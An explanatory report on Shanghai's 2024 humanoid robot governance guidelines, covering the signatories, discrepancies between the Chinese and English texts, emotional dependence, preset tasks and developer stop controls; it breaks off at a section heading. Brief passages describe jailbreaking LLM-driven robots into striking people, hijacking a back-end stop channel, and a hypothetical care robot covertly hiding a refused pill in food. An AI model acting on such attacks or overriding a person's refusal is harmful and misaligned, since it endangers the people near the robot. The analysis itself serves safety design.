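# Shanghai's 2024 Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance

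## Who issued the Guidelines and how they were released

The Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance (人形机器人治理导则) are a Chinese code of conduct for organisations that develop, make, sell or use humanoid robots, meaning robots that have a human-like body, run on AI and can do varied tasks. Five Shanghai organisations signed the code. One of them, the Shanghai Law Society, presented it on 6 July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. The code has 30 short articles. Organisations adopt it by signing, and no court or regulator enforces it as law.

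In mid-2024 humanoid robots were still mostly exhibits. OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) reported that eighteen were on show at the conference and that Tesla's Optimus stood motionless behind glass. But in November 2023 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which steers robot industry policy, had published guidance that aimed for mass production by 2025 and world leadership by 2027, according to Firstpost's *China publishes the first set of regulations* (2024). *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development* (Oitzman, 2024) noted that there was no official safety standard for humanoids, so every buyer had to make its own risk assessment before putting one to work. The American robot Digit, already in commercial use in a warehouse, worked in an area that people stayed out of.

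Shanghai already had its own action plan for the intelligent robot industry, *上海市促进智能机器人产业高质量创新发展行动方案（2023-2025 年）* (2023), which five city departments issued on 19 October 2023. The plan begins by defining an intelligent robot as one that can perceive, reason and decide, and can work with some autonomy in unstructured or changing surroundings. The Guidelines do not define a humanoid robot, so it is unclear whether they cover, say, a torso with two arms on a wheeled base.

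Shanghai also passed China's first province-level AI regulation in 2022 and set up an expert committee on AI ethics that year. Three declarations had come out of the city too: an initiative on AI and the future rule of law, a text on the responsibilities of young people in the age of AI, and a set of guidelines on AI safety and the rule of law (人工智能安全与法治导则). The last title already uses the word 导则, which Chinese bodies use for technical or practical guidance, not for statutes. The 2024 Guidelines are a declaration of this kind, not legislation.

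### The release

The Rule of Law Forum (法治论坛) was one of the conference's sub-forums. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's programme for it, *议程|2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛*, allotted six minutes to the Guidelines. Jiang Ping, president of the Shanghai Law Society, was to chair an opening session at nine with addresses by Mao Zhonghua, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, Miao Shengming of the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution service) and Gan Zangchun, a vice-president of the China Law Society. An hour of talks was to follow, then a panel with executives from the technology companies JD, Tencent and Baidu. Shi Weidong, full-time vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society and deputy director of the city's AI ethics committee, had the slot for the Guidelines, from 11:41 to 11:47. Similarly short slots were to follow for a "blue book" on AI law and a data compliance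 platform. The programme included no time to debate or vote on the articles.

The presence of senior judges and prosecutors gave the morning some authority, but it did not make the Guidelines law. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national laws, and local congresses such as Shanghai's pass local regulations. The Supreme People's Court can bind lower courts on how to apply a law, but it does so through formal judicial interpretations, not conference addresses. The city government did not sign the text either, although it co-hosts WAIC with several ministries and an article on its English portal, *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024), referred to an "official release".

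### Who wrote the text and who signed it

The trade newspaper China Electronics News gives the clearest account of who drafted the Guidelines. Its short notice of 12 July 2024, printed on the same page as an interview by Wang (2024), *人形机器人伺服系统三大难点待突破*, credited the Law Society with leading the drafting (牵头制订) and named the other four organisations as co-signatories. English reports tended to omit this distinction. OODA Loop, for example, described the document as "penned by five Shanghai-based industry organisations".

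The word "lead" implies that others helped with the drafting, but the published text lists no drafters. The release session gives one clue to who may have been involved. Its two moderators, Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics and Wang Huawei of Peking University, had both written for a special issue on humanoid robots and the rule of law in *Oriental Law* (东方法学), the Law Society's journal, so the Society had collected academic work on the subject before it released the Guidelines. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference programme lists the two as moderators and authors for the journal, not as drafters of the Guidelines.

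Under Article 29 of the Chinese text, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *人形机器人治理导则*, the Rule of Law Forum organises the release and later revision of the Guidelines. The English version mistranslates this to mean that the forum has already revised them. The forum is an annual event with no evident staff of its own, so the work presumably falls to the Law Society, which fits Shi's promise in July 2024 that the Society would publish updates.

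The five signatories are very different kinds of body.

The Shanghai Law Society (上海市法学会) is an association of legal scholars and practitioners and the city's counterpart to the national China Law Society. It has close ties to the courts and prosecutors, as its guest list showed, but it cannot make laws.

The National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center (国家地方共建人形机器人创新中心) is the only signatory that builds robots. Humanoid Robots (Shanghai) Co., founded in December 2023, runs it. The centre began as a Shanghai manufacturing innovation centre and received its "national and local" title in May 2024, less than two months before it signed. China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025) described it as the country's first national-level public platform. Two days before the Guidelines were released, the centre unveiled Qinglong (青龙),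 a full-size humanoid with 43 powered degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), and opened its hardware and software designs to other developers.

This centre, the only signatory with a product to sell, has since gained considerable influence over technical standards that may later bind its competitors. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that the centre and industry partners issued two standards, one on the vocabulary of humanoid robots and one on grades of machine intelligence. The centre also helped launch an international standard for humanoid robot data sets, according to the Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026). Jiang Lei, the centre's chief scientist and a speaker at the 2024 forum, is now a deputy chairman of MIIT's committee on humanoid robot standards. The membership list published by SESEC (2026),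 a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, also includes Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two of the best-known Chinese robot makers.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会) is a trade association. Its secretary-general, Zhong Junhao, was down to speak on the forum's industry panel.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Standardization Technical Committee (上海市人工智能标准化技术委员会) is an expert committee for the city's technical standards on AI. It signed the Guidelines, but this did not make them a local standard. Shanghai's local standards go through their own procedure of drafting, comment and approval and carry a number beginning with DB31, and the Guidelines have no number.

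The last of the five signatories is the Shanghai Court Digital Economy Judicial Research and Practice (Jiading) Base (上海法院数字经济司法研究及实践（嘉定）基地), a research unit of the city's courts in the outlying district of Jiading. The base does not decide cases, so its signature does not mean that judges have endorsed the Guidelines or will apply them, despite the word "court" in its name.

The signatories at the release included no government department, no consumer or labour group, no one from outside Shanghai and none of the big commercial robot makers. Tesla had a robot in the exhibition hall but did not sign. That is a narrow base for a text with a chapter on global governance, and it explains why the drafters left the list open for others to join.

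### The text and its two versions

The 30 articles fall into six chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Number | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Goals and Visions (目标愿景) | 1–5 | 5 | Ethics, safety, dignity, coexistence of humans and robots |
| II. Basic Guidelines (基本遵循) | 6–9 | 4 | Human values, transparency of algorithms, lawful use |
| III. Innovative Development (创新发展) | 10–16 | 7 | Investment, supply chains, standards, patents, training of talent |
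| IV. Risk Management (风险管理) | 17–22 | 6 | Duties of developers and users, data protection, interruption |
| V. Global Governance (全球治理) | 23–28 | 6 | International rules, life-cycle management, public reporting, user education |
| VI. Supplementary Provisions (附则) | 29–30 | 2 | Revision and signature |

The longest chapter is on promoting the industry, which matches the emphasis of MIIT's guidance eight months earlier. Under Article 10, governments, companies and universities should put more money into humanoid robots, and Article 16 provides for a worldwide partnership programme. The heading of Chapter V is a little misleading, since safety checks over a robot's life (Article 25) and lessons for users (Article 27) are as much domestic matters as global ones.

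The Guidelines appeared in Chinese and English together, with no rule on which version prevails. The two versions sometimes differ, as Article 29 shows, so a foreign company that relied on the English when signing could find that it had agreed to something slightly different from what its Shanghai co-signatories agreed to. The Chinese is the better guide to what the drafters meant, because they were Chinese lawyers writing for a Chinese forum, and the English reads like a translation, loose in places.

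The English version begins with a short preamble on the aims of the Guidelines, while the Chinese version starts at Article 1. The preamble's sentences do appear in Chinese in the July 2024 notice beside Wang's interview, and again eight months later in Xinmin Weekly (2025). Probably a Chinese preamble, or at least a Chinese press release with the same wording, existed and whoever posted the Chinese text left it out.

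The widely available Chinese copy, which the justice bureau of Shanghai's Qingpu district reposted with a credit to the Law Society, also has a misprint. It omits the character for four from the number of Article 24, on building rules by consensus, leaving 第二十条 ("Article 20"). That copy therefore has two articles numbered 20, and the real one covers privacy and data. The English version numbers Article 24 correctly.

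### Errors in the press

Much of the English-language coverage goes back to a report in the South China Morning Post, which Oitzman and Werner both credited in *China issues guidelines for humanoid robots*. Other outlets introduced several mistakes as they retold the story, and some of them still circulate.

Sources disagree on the release date. Tech Edition's *Shanghai publishes the first humanoid robot guidelines in China* put it at 1 July. China Electronics News and a law firm note, Pioneer Legal's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* (2024), gave 6 July. OODA Loop's brief said Saturday, which matches 6 July. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* named only four of the five signatories. It omitted the humanoid robot centre, so readers would not have learned from it that a robot builder had signed.

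Firstpost made a more serious error about the document's legal force. It called the document China's "first set of regulations" on humanoids and wrote that manufacturers "must" keep their products from threatening human safety. Werner wrote, more accurately, that makers "are advised" to take precautions. Firstpost's error is understandable because many of the Chinese articles use 应当 or 应, and Chinese statutes use the same word for a legal duty. But the word is binding only in a text adopted by a body with the power to legislate, and no such body had adopted the Guidelines. According to the Hangzhou government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026), Hangzhou was the first Chinese city to legislate specifically for robots with embodied intelligence (AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body). Its regulation took effect on 1 May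 2026, almost two years after the Guidelines were released.

Under Article 18, users should receive training, but neither that article nor Article 27, on public education, names the maker as the one to provide it. Even careful reports got this wrong. OODA Loop wrote that makers should train users in the ethical and lawful use of the machines, and IoT World Today went further, writing that companies "must" do so.

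The Chinese press described the Guidelines as the industry's first governance document for humanoid robots released by open signature (以开放签署方式发布), meaning that other organisations could add their names afterwards. This is a narrower claim than "first-ever".

Two other documents are easy to confuse with the Guidelines. The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance came out at the same conference but deals with AI in general (New Atlas, 2024). The Ministry of Science and Technology, not the Shanghai signatories, issued national ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026).

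## What the Guidelines mean by safety, dignity and human values

The principles are in Chapters I and II, and most have no grammatical subject. Article 3 begins with "ensure" and Article 4 with "advocate", but neither specifies who should do so. Chinese officials often write policy documents this way, and in those documents readers can assume that the government will act. But no government department signed the Guidelines, so a company that signs has to work out which of these sentences it has promised to carry out.

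### Safety and security

Under Article 3, the design and use of humanoid robots should not threaten human 安全 (*anquan*) and should safeguard human dignity and 安全. The Chinese word covers both "safety", which in English mostly concerns accidents, and "security", which mostly concerns deliberate attack. A robot that falls on a child and a robot whose camera a stranger has taken over are both 安全 problems. The English version published by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference uses "security" in the first half of Article 3 and "safety" in the second, so English readers may look for a distinction that isn't in the Chinese. In Article 18, which bars users from jeopardising "social security", the phrase means the safety of society, not pensions.

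A broad meaning of "safety" suits a machine that is both heavy and online, because an intruder who controls its arms can hurt someone. But Article 3 rules out any threat instead of setting an acceptable level of risk, and no maker can promise that. A full-size humanoid on two legs has to correct its balance constantly and may fall if it loses power, so it poses some threat to anyone standing near it. Safety engineers normally estimate how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, then reduce the risk to a level they can justify.

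National regulators have since begun to split the subject into parts that a laboratory can test. On 2 December 2026, MIIT proposed nine projects for mandatory national standards on humanoids, one of them on ethics. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the other eight, which cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine. The term 安全 covers both mechanical safety and cryptography, which need different tests and different engineers.

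### Dignity and human values

Article 6 is clearer about who must act, because it covers design and manufacture and so applies to the companies that design and make the robots. Under the Chinese text, these companies must follow human values and ethical principles and must not endanger (不得危害) human life, dignity and freedom. The English version says they should adhere to those values and principles, "ensuring the preservation of" human life, dignity and freedom.

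The two versions can lead to different robots. Suppose a humanoid is washing up when its owner has a stroke. If its maker only has to avoid endangering life, the maker has arguably complied with Article 6 even if the robot keeps washing up. If the maker has to ensure the preservation of life, it would need to build a robot that notices and calls for help. The English version therefore requires more, although its tone is softer because it omits 不得, the usual term for a prohibition in Chinese statutes. In both languages, Article 3 mentions safeguarding people, but only as a general aim.

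Neither article defines dignity. Chinese law has a narrower term, 人格尊严 (personal dignity), which Article 38 of the Constitution and Article 109 of the Civil Code protect. The Guidelines instead use 人类尊严 (human dignity), which can mean the dignity of humankind as well as that of one person. It is unclear whether a robot violates human dignity only when it degrades a particular person, or also when, for example, a factory makes its workers keep pace with it.

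"Human ethics" and "human values" are no more definite. Article 2 calls for the prompt drafting of ethical norms that humanoid robots should obey, but names no author or date. Designers who followed Article 6 in July 2024 therefore had to comply with principles that Article 2 treated as unwritten. The closest the Guidelines come to a list of values is a phrase in Article 23, 全人类共同价值, "the common values of all humanity". Xi Jinping used the phrase at the United Nations in 2015 to refer to peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. That list gives an engineer little help in deciding how a robot should answer a confused patient.

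Article 15 also mentions "value alignment" (价值对齐), a term AI researchers use for getting a system to pursue what people actually want. But the article is about staff training and joint research, so the term may equally mean that lawyers and engineers should come to share standards.

### Symbiosis and transparency

Article 4 promotes "human-robot symbiosis" (人机共生). It evidently means a beneficial relationship, although symbiosis in biology doesn't always benefit both species. The article ends with robots serving the development of human society, and it gives the robot no interests of its own. The English version translates the second of the two mentions of symbiosis as "collaboration", which is easier to picture but could also describe people working together.

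The article creates no duty that anyone could check, and the phrase has become something of an industry slogan. The World Robot Conference used it in August 2026 in an initiative on robots as a force for good, according to a Yicai editorial, *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控* (2026). The editorial also says the public worries about whether robots will serve people or people will serve robots. "Symbiosis" leaves that question open, and only the last clause of Article 4 answers it.

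Article 7 covers transparency and explainability. Transparency is roughly how much outsiders can learn about a model, such as what it does and what data it was trained on. Explainability is whether someone can give an intelligible reason for a particular decision. In the Chinese text, both should be continually improved to "promote" (促进) decisions and behaviour that people can understand and effectively control. The English text uses "ensure", which is much stronger.

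The weaker Chinese verb is more realistic because many humanoids run on large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements, and even their developers often cannot trace why an arm moved left. Article 7 also does not specify who should be able to understand the robot. An engineer looking for a fault needs technical records, while an owner may only want to know why the robot has stopped in the hallway. A maker could claim to have improved explainability by serving engineers well, even if it served owners badly.

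### Growth and safety

Chapter III is about building an industry. Besides the investment and partnership schemes in Articles 10 and 16, it promotes connected supply chains (Article 11), research that quickly becomes products (12), a unified system of technical standards (13), intellectual property protection (14) and talent training (15). Only Articles 13 and 15 mention safety.

Standards have since grown more visibly than any other part of this programme. In August 2026 MIIT published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them, according to China.org.cn's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Unlike the Guidelines, the draft defines humanoid robots, describing them as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously.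 The definition still leaves some doubt about whether a robot with a human-like torso on wheels qualifies.

There is a good argument for putting growth and safety in one document. Families will not buy a machine that frightens them, and one widely reported injury could hurt every maker's sales. Sales pay for testing, and pilot projects reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Yicai made the commercial argument that companies gain a competitive advantage by building ethics into their designs, while showy products fade once the hype collapses. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that makers would ship nearly 6.48 million humanoids worldwide in 2035, about 3.33 million of them in China. It also described demand as high in home care, elderly care and childcare, where trust matters most.

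This holds better in the long run than in the short run. A start-up with six months of money left may gain more from selling its robot now than from testing it for another six months. If the robot then injures someone, the victim and the start-up's competitors suffer much of the harm. Article 16 encourages demonstration users around the world and Article 3 rules out any threat to people, but the Guidelines give signatories no order of priority for such a case. Articles 7 and 14 can also conflict, since a maker that opens its models to inspection may give up some of its trade secrets.

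The wording can fairly be read as ranking the provisions, because Article 6 contains a prohibition, whereas Articles 10 to 12 only "advocate" (倡导), and a prohibition normally outweighs an encouragement. This reading would stop a maker from selling a robot that it knew to be dangerous. It does not help the start-up much, because testing lowers risk gradually and Article 6 does not specify how much risk amounts to endangering life. A sentence giving safety priority in cases of doubt would have helped more.

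The conflict has become less theoretical since 2024. Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026), citing an MIIT official quoted in the Global Times, reported that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and was expected to produce more than 100,000 over the full year.

### A companion robot for an elderly owner

Suppose an 82-year-old widow lives alone and her son buys her a companion humanoid. It reminds her to take her pills, helps her out of her chair and talks with her in the evenings. After some months she confides in it more than in her son. She turns down invitations from neighbours, and when the robot is away for repair she cries and stops eating properly.

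The robot has not injured or restrained her, but whether it has harmed her dignity depends on what dignity means. On one view, she is an adult who has found company she likes, and it would be an insult to treat her affection as a sign that something is wrong with her. On another, the maker has used her loneliness for profit by producing that affection with a machine that feels nothing for her, perhaps to keep her paying a subscription. Both views are reasonable, and the facts that would help to decide between them are mostly about how the product behaves, such as whether it encourages her to see her neighbours and how it responds when she wants to end a conversation.

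The Guidelines address emotional dependence on robots in Article 27, under user education. The article calls for a system to teach users about safety risks and spread general knowledge about humanoids, to prevent "inappropriate emotional dependence" (不适当的情感依赖) and reduce misuse and abuse. The word "inappropriate" implies that some dependence is acceptable, but the article gives no test for deciding which. Listing dependence alongside misuse also suggests that a user who becomes attached to a robot is handling it wrongly.

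Education has some value here, since a short course might have led the son to keep up his visits. But the widow probably already knows that her companion is a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. If the widow has dementia, she may not remember what the course taught her.

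Article 27 imposes no design requirements on the maker. A signatory could make the robot sound hurt whenever its owner said goodnight, hand out a leaflet on emotional dependence, and claim to have followed the article. Article 6 forbids designs that endanger dignity, which may include this one, but the maker could dispute that because the Guidelines nowhere connect dignity with emotional dependence.

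Later Chinese texts put more of the responsibility on the industry. In July 2026 two industry bodies, the China Humanoid Robot 100 forum (中国人形机器人百人会) and the China Machinery Industry Federation, published a joint initiative, also voluntary, on emotional-companion humanoids. They asked companies to build ethics into product design, development and advertising as well as use, according to IT Home's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展* (2026). In the commentary *情感陪伴机器人*, Li Yanjie (2026) welcomed the initiative and argued that highly human-like design may cause irrational dependence, with old people and children at higher risk. If that is right, the remedy should start with the design rather than with teaching users. The science ministry's November 2026 ethics guidelines likewise bar developers from optimising for stronger attachment, as Phoenix Finance's *科技部为机器人划伦理红线* (2026) reported.

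### The ethics standard that MIIT proposed in December 2026

The ethics project among MIIT's nine projects is called *Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements* (人形机器人 伦理设计要求). According to Xinhua, the planned standard would require a humanoid, while it is on, to keep notifying people that it is a robot. It would limit excessive emotional companionship and forbid makers from inducing emotional dependence. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact beforehand, and each robot would need a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode.

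For now this is a project to write a standard. MIIT opened all nine projects for public comment from 3 to 9 December 2026. In its Chinese notice, it asked for opinions on 制修订计划项目, meaning projects in the plan for making and revising standards. Modern Robotics described the ethics text as a "draft mandatory ethics standard", which makes it sound further along than it is. Makers do not have to comply until the authorities approve the project and issue a finished standard.

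Stan quoted the ministry as warning that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens dignity, a connection the Guidelines don't make. On that view, the widow's attachment can be a question of dignity, and the maker is responsible for addressing it in the design. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three of the largest Chinese makers, are helping to draft the standard, so the companies that would have to build the switch have a say in what it must do.

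The planned rules would help the widow unevenly. Constant notice would mostly repeat what she already knows. The switch works only if somebody presses it, and the person most attached to the robot is the least likely to do so. If her son pressed it, she might feel that he had taken a friend away. Requiring consent before intimate contact is sensible for a companion, but it could be awkward in care work if "intimate" includes washing or lifting, and the published summary does not define the word. The ban on inducing dependence would probably help her most, because it applies to the maker whatever she or her son chooses. For instance, it would give a regulator grounds to object to the hurt voice at bedtime.

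Much will depend on how the drafters define "excessive" companionship, a term as vague as "inappropriate" dependence in Article 27. They cannot simply ban warmth, since the ministry accepts that companionship has benefits, especially for older people, as Modern Robotics reported, citing the BBC's Chinese service. A usable test might be based on the robot's behavior, such as whether it discourages its owner from ending a conversation, because a laboratory can check that but cannot easily measure how attached to a machine a person should be.

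The plan also covers social fairness, which the Guidelines address only in Article 8's call for "inclusive" development. One proposal, which Modern Robotics took from the German site heise and the BBC, is that makers should not put basic safety and care functions behind a paywall. For the widow, that could mean the robot still helps her out of her chair after her subscription lapses.

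## Risk control, fixed tasks and the power to interrupt a robot

Chapter IV (Articles 17 to 22) is the most practical part of the Guidelines. Article 9, on warning systems and misuse, and Article 25, on safety checks over a robot's life, belong with it even though they are in other chapters.

### Who owes what

Under the Chinese text of Article 17, developers, makers, sellers and users bear the duties that laws and rules give them (依法依规承担相应义务), so the article adds none of its own. It also encourages (鼓励) the creation of bodies to study robot ethics and review compliance. The state already asked more of some companies. Under the national ethics review measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), an organisation that works on AI should set up a review committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas.

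| Actor | Duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Legal duties; privacy in design; warning and interruption procedures | 17, 20, 22 |
| Makers | Legal duties; privacy in manufacture; no illegal use of robots | 17, 20, 21 |
| Sellers | Legal duties | 17 |
| Users | Legal duties; training; lawful and ethical use; data protection in use | 17, 18, 20, 21 |
| No one named | Warning and emergency systems; keeping to preset tasks; life-cycle checks | 9, 19, 21, 25 |

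The Guidelines place few demands on sellers, although a shop meets the buyer and could easily give the training that Article 18 expects users to take. Training the owner also leaves grandchildren, cleaners and delivery workers who come near the robot untrained. Aaron Prather's slides for the standards body ASTM, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, list contact with untrained users among the risks that existing standards do not cover.

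Article 9 calls for early warning, emergency response and monitoring of misuse, and Article 21 calls for much the same against illegal use by producers and users. The English version of Article 21 has "unauthorized use" for 违法应用 (illegal use), but a hobbyist who installs home-made software on a robot may lack the maker's permission without breaking any law. A company can monitor its own robots, but a warning system for the whole industry would need a regulator or the police, and neither signed the Guidelines.

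Article 21 also does not cover attacks by outsiders. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that robots run by language models can inherit the models' weakness to "jailbreaking", in which an attacker words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. An attacker could use this to make a robot run into people. Someone without access to the controls might also trigger a dangerous movement by placing a misleading sign or staging a scene in front of the robot's camera.

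On privacy, Article 20 mostly refers to existing law and technical standards. Hua Jie (2024) argued in *人形机器人对不同类型隐私的影响及法律应对* that humanoids intrude on privacy more covertly and deeply because they look human, perceive their surroundings and hold conversations. Hua considered the risk greater in medicine, finance and education than in shops or entertainment, and proposed clear consent standards and special rules for high-risk settings. Article 20 doesn't distinguish between these settings or address visitors, who may not know that the robot is recording them.

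Article 25 calls for safety assessment and certification during design and manufacture, regular maintenance and inspection during use, and clean disposal and recycling when the robot is discarded. Covering the robot's whole life makes sense, since a knee joint that passed in the factory may be worn three years later. But the article names no certifier and sets no inspection interval or pass mark. Its end-of-life clause concerns waste and materials, but an old household robot may also store a map of the home and recordings of the family.

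### Preset rules and learned movement

Under Article 19, the use of humanoid robots should follow rules and procedures set in advance, and no one may change a task's goal or method "without permission" (擅自). The word 擅自 normally describes people's actions, and the grammatical subject is the "application" (应用) of robots, so the article may restrict operators as well as machines. On that reading, a warehouse that retrains its robot for a new job needs someone's permission, but neither language version specifies whose.

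The rule suits an industrial arm that repeats one programmed path. Many humanoids instead run on learned policies, which are neural networks that engineers train in simulation or on recordings of people guiding the robot. With a learned policy, nobody decides in advance where each joint will be at a given moment.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should update its reading of its own body at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, or 50 times a second. If every new computation counted as a change of method, a robot that met the standard could not walk without breaching Article 19.

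A workable reading of "method" is the limits within which the robot chooses its movements, such as its top speed, how hard it may push and which rooms it may enter. The national standards advise a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half a normal strolling pace. On this reading, a robot fetching a glass of water could walk round a chair or use its other hand without permission, but it could not speed past a child to save time.

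This reading works less well for choices that aren't about movement. Suppose a care robot is told to give its owner a pill at eight o'clock. She refuses it, so the robot crushes the pill into her yoghurt. The robot has kept the same goal and broken no limit on speed or force, but most people would call this a serious unauthorised change of method. A preset rule would prevent it only if somebody had thought to forbid hiding medicine in food. Engineers can list physical limits fairly completely, but they can't list every unacceptable way to carry out a task.

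Strict obedience can also cause harm. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, quotes George Pappas's point that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. If the owner reaches across the mug, the robot should stop pouring, whatever its instructions. Articles 3 and 6, on safety and human life, would require that too. So Article 19 makes most sense if a robot may always do less than its instructions allow, by slowing down or asking, but needs permission to do more.

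Article 19 is harder to apply to robots that keep learning after sale. In Xinmin Weekly, the philosopher Yang Qingfeng argued for firm value alignment in a humanoid's basic ethical settings, but against limiting its capacity to evolve, and wanted to leave it some room to learn unsupervised. Article 19 seems to rule out such learning unless permission to learn counts as permission for whatever the robot learns. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more practical. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* explains that the maker's risk assessment must cover the machine's intended evolution and its level of autonomy. A maker can therefore sell a robot that changes after sale if the risk assessment covers the intended changes.

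### When a developer may stop a robot

Article 22 asks developers to set up one procedure that warns of risk and another that interrupts the robot from the back end (后台), which normally means the developer's own servers. The English version uses the phrase "background interrupt protocols", which sounds more like software running unnoticed on the robot.

In the Chinese text, interrupt control applies only when the user cannot control the robot and the robot is violating, or may violate, the law or ethics. The English text joins these two conditions with "or", so either is enough.

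The difference matters when a thief steers a humanoid through a neighbour's window. The thief has full control, so the Chinese condition is not met and the case falls under Article 21, on illegal use. Under the English version, the developer should be able to stop the robot. The English version also covers a robot that ignores its owner and walks in circles round an empty garden, because the owner has lost control. The Chinese version probably doesn't, because the robot is violating little or nothing. Overall, the English version gives developers more power over robots that other people own, and more to monitor.

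The condition in the Chinese text is awkward for plain malfunctions. If a broken sensor makes a robot's arm jerk near someone's face, the developer has to treat the danger as a "state contrary to law or ethics" before Article 22 applies. Most developers would, but a reference to danger would have been simpler. It is also unclear who gets to interrupt the robot, because the pronoun 其 ("its" or "their") could refer to the developers or the users. It more likely refers to the developers, since the procedure runs from the back end and the user has already lost control.

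The national AI ethics norms of 2021, *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, give people the right to stop an AI system at any time, without having to show a violation. Article 22 of the Guidelines can serve as a backup to this right, but the Guidelines don't call for a stop control that the user can reach. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, complained that humanoids lacked even the "easy big red button".

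### Cutting power to a robot on two legs

Engineers distinguish several kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest in a controlled way, then cuts the power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually take either. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a walking humanoid's fall after a Category 0 stop may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

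A humanoid may be bending over an elderly man to help him out of a chair when the developer's server detects a fault. If the developer cuts the power, the robot may fall on him. In a controlled stop, the robot would let go of him, step back and kneel before switching off. This takes a few seconds and relies on sensors and balancing software that may themselves be faulty, so a careful design would include a separate, simpler controller that can lower the robot when the main one fails. Article 22 requires only that the developer be able to interrupt the robot, so a maker that simply cut the power would comply.

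International standards don't yet settle the matter. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group of the engineering association IEEE identified falling as the main safety problem for humanoids. IEEE's later report (2025) focused on three gaps in existing standards: classification, stability and human-robot interaction.

The most relevant safety standard in preparation is ISO 25785-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The standard was a committee draft in June 2026, with further rounds of comment and voting ahead. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished, with no release date announced. Work on the planned European version began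 in January 2026, according to the *prEN ISO 25785-1* entry from DIN, the German standards institute.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover the man in the chair. For homes, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on service robots. A new edition of that standard was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique. ISO also has a final draft on testing how legged robots walk, but its tests measure performance, not safety.

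### The stop channel as a target

A developer that can use its servers to stop one robot can probably stop thousands. If an intruder gained the same access, every humanoid of that model might freeze or fall at once, including those on stairs or holding someone's arm. A thief could also stop a single robot guarding a building.

Developers can reduce the risk by having each robot check a cryptographic signature before it obeys a command, restricting the channel to stop commands so that an intruder cannot steer the robot, and requiring a second person's approval before stopping many robots at once. A lost connection is harder to handle. If a robot shuts down whenever it goes offline, anyone with a radio jammer can disable it, but if it carries on as normal, the developer cannot stop it when it is dangerous. Having an offline robot continue slowly, with fewer permitted tasks, is probably a reasonable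 compromise for most homes.

None of this is in Article 22, and Article 20 protects data but not commands. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

Articles 20 and 22 can also conflict. To warn of unlawful or unethical behaviour in a home, a developer needs to know what is happening there, which could mean receiving sound and video from the living room. The robot could analyse the recordings itself and send only an alert, but the developer would then have little evidence for deciding whether to stop it.

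### Who decides that conduct is unethical

Suppose a humanoid robot looks after a man with dementia, and his daughter has set it to stand in front of the door if he tries to go out at night. One evening he tries to leave, the robot blocks his way, he shouts at it to move, and the developer receives an alert. The daughter thinks the robot is keeping him alive, but he thinks it is imprisoning him.

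Under the Chinese version of Article 22, the developer's power to interrupt the robot depends largely on who the "user" is. If the daughter is the user, she can control the robot, so the developer has no grounds to interrupt it. If the father is the user, he cannot control it, and the developer must decide whether blocking the door is unethical. The Guidelines do not define "user" or say who settles such a dispute. The developer is badly placed to settle it because it doesn't know the man, has only seconds to decide, and has a commercial interest in avoiding both an accident and an angry customer. The review bodies that Article 17 encourages would be more independent but far too slow.

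A better division would let the developer stop the robot at once when someone faces physical danger, and otherwise refer the question to a person who knows the situation. A review body could later examine disputed cases and set rules for future ones. The case at the door would still be hard, because both letting the man out and keeping him in may put him in danger.

### The science ministry's guidelines of November 2026

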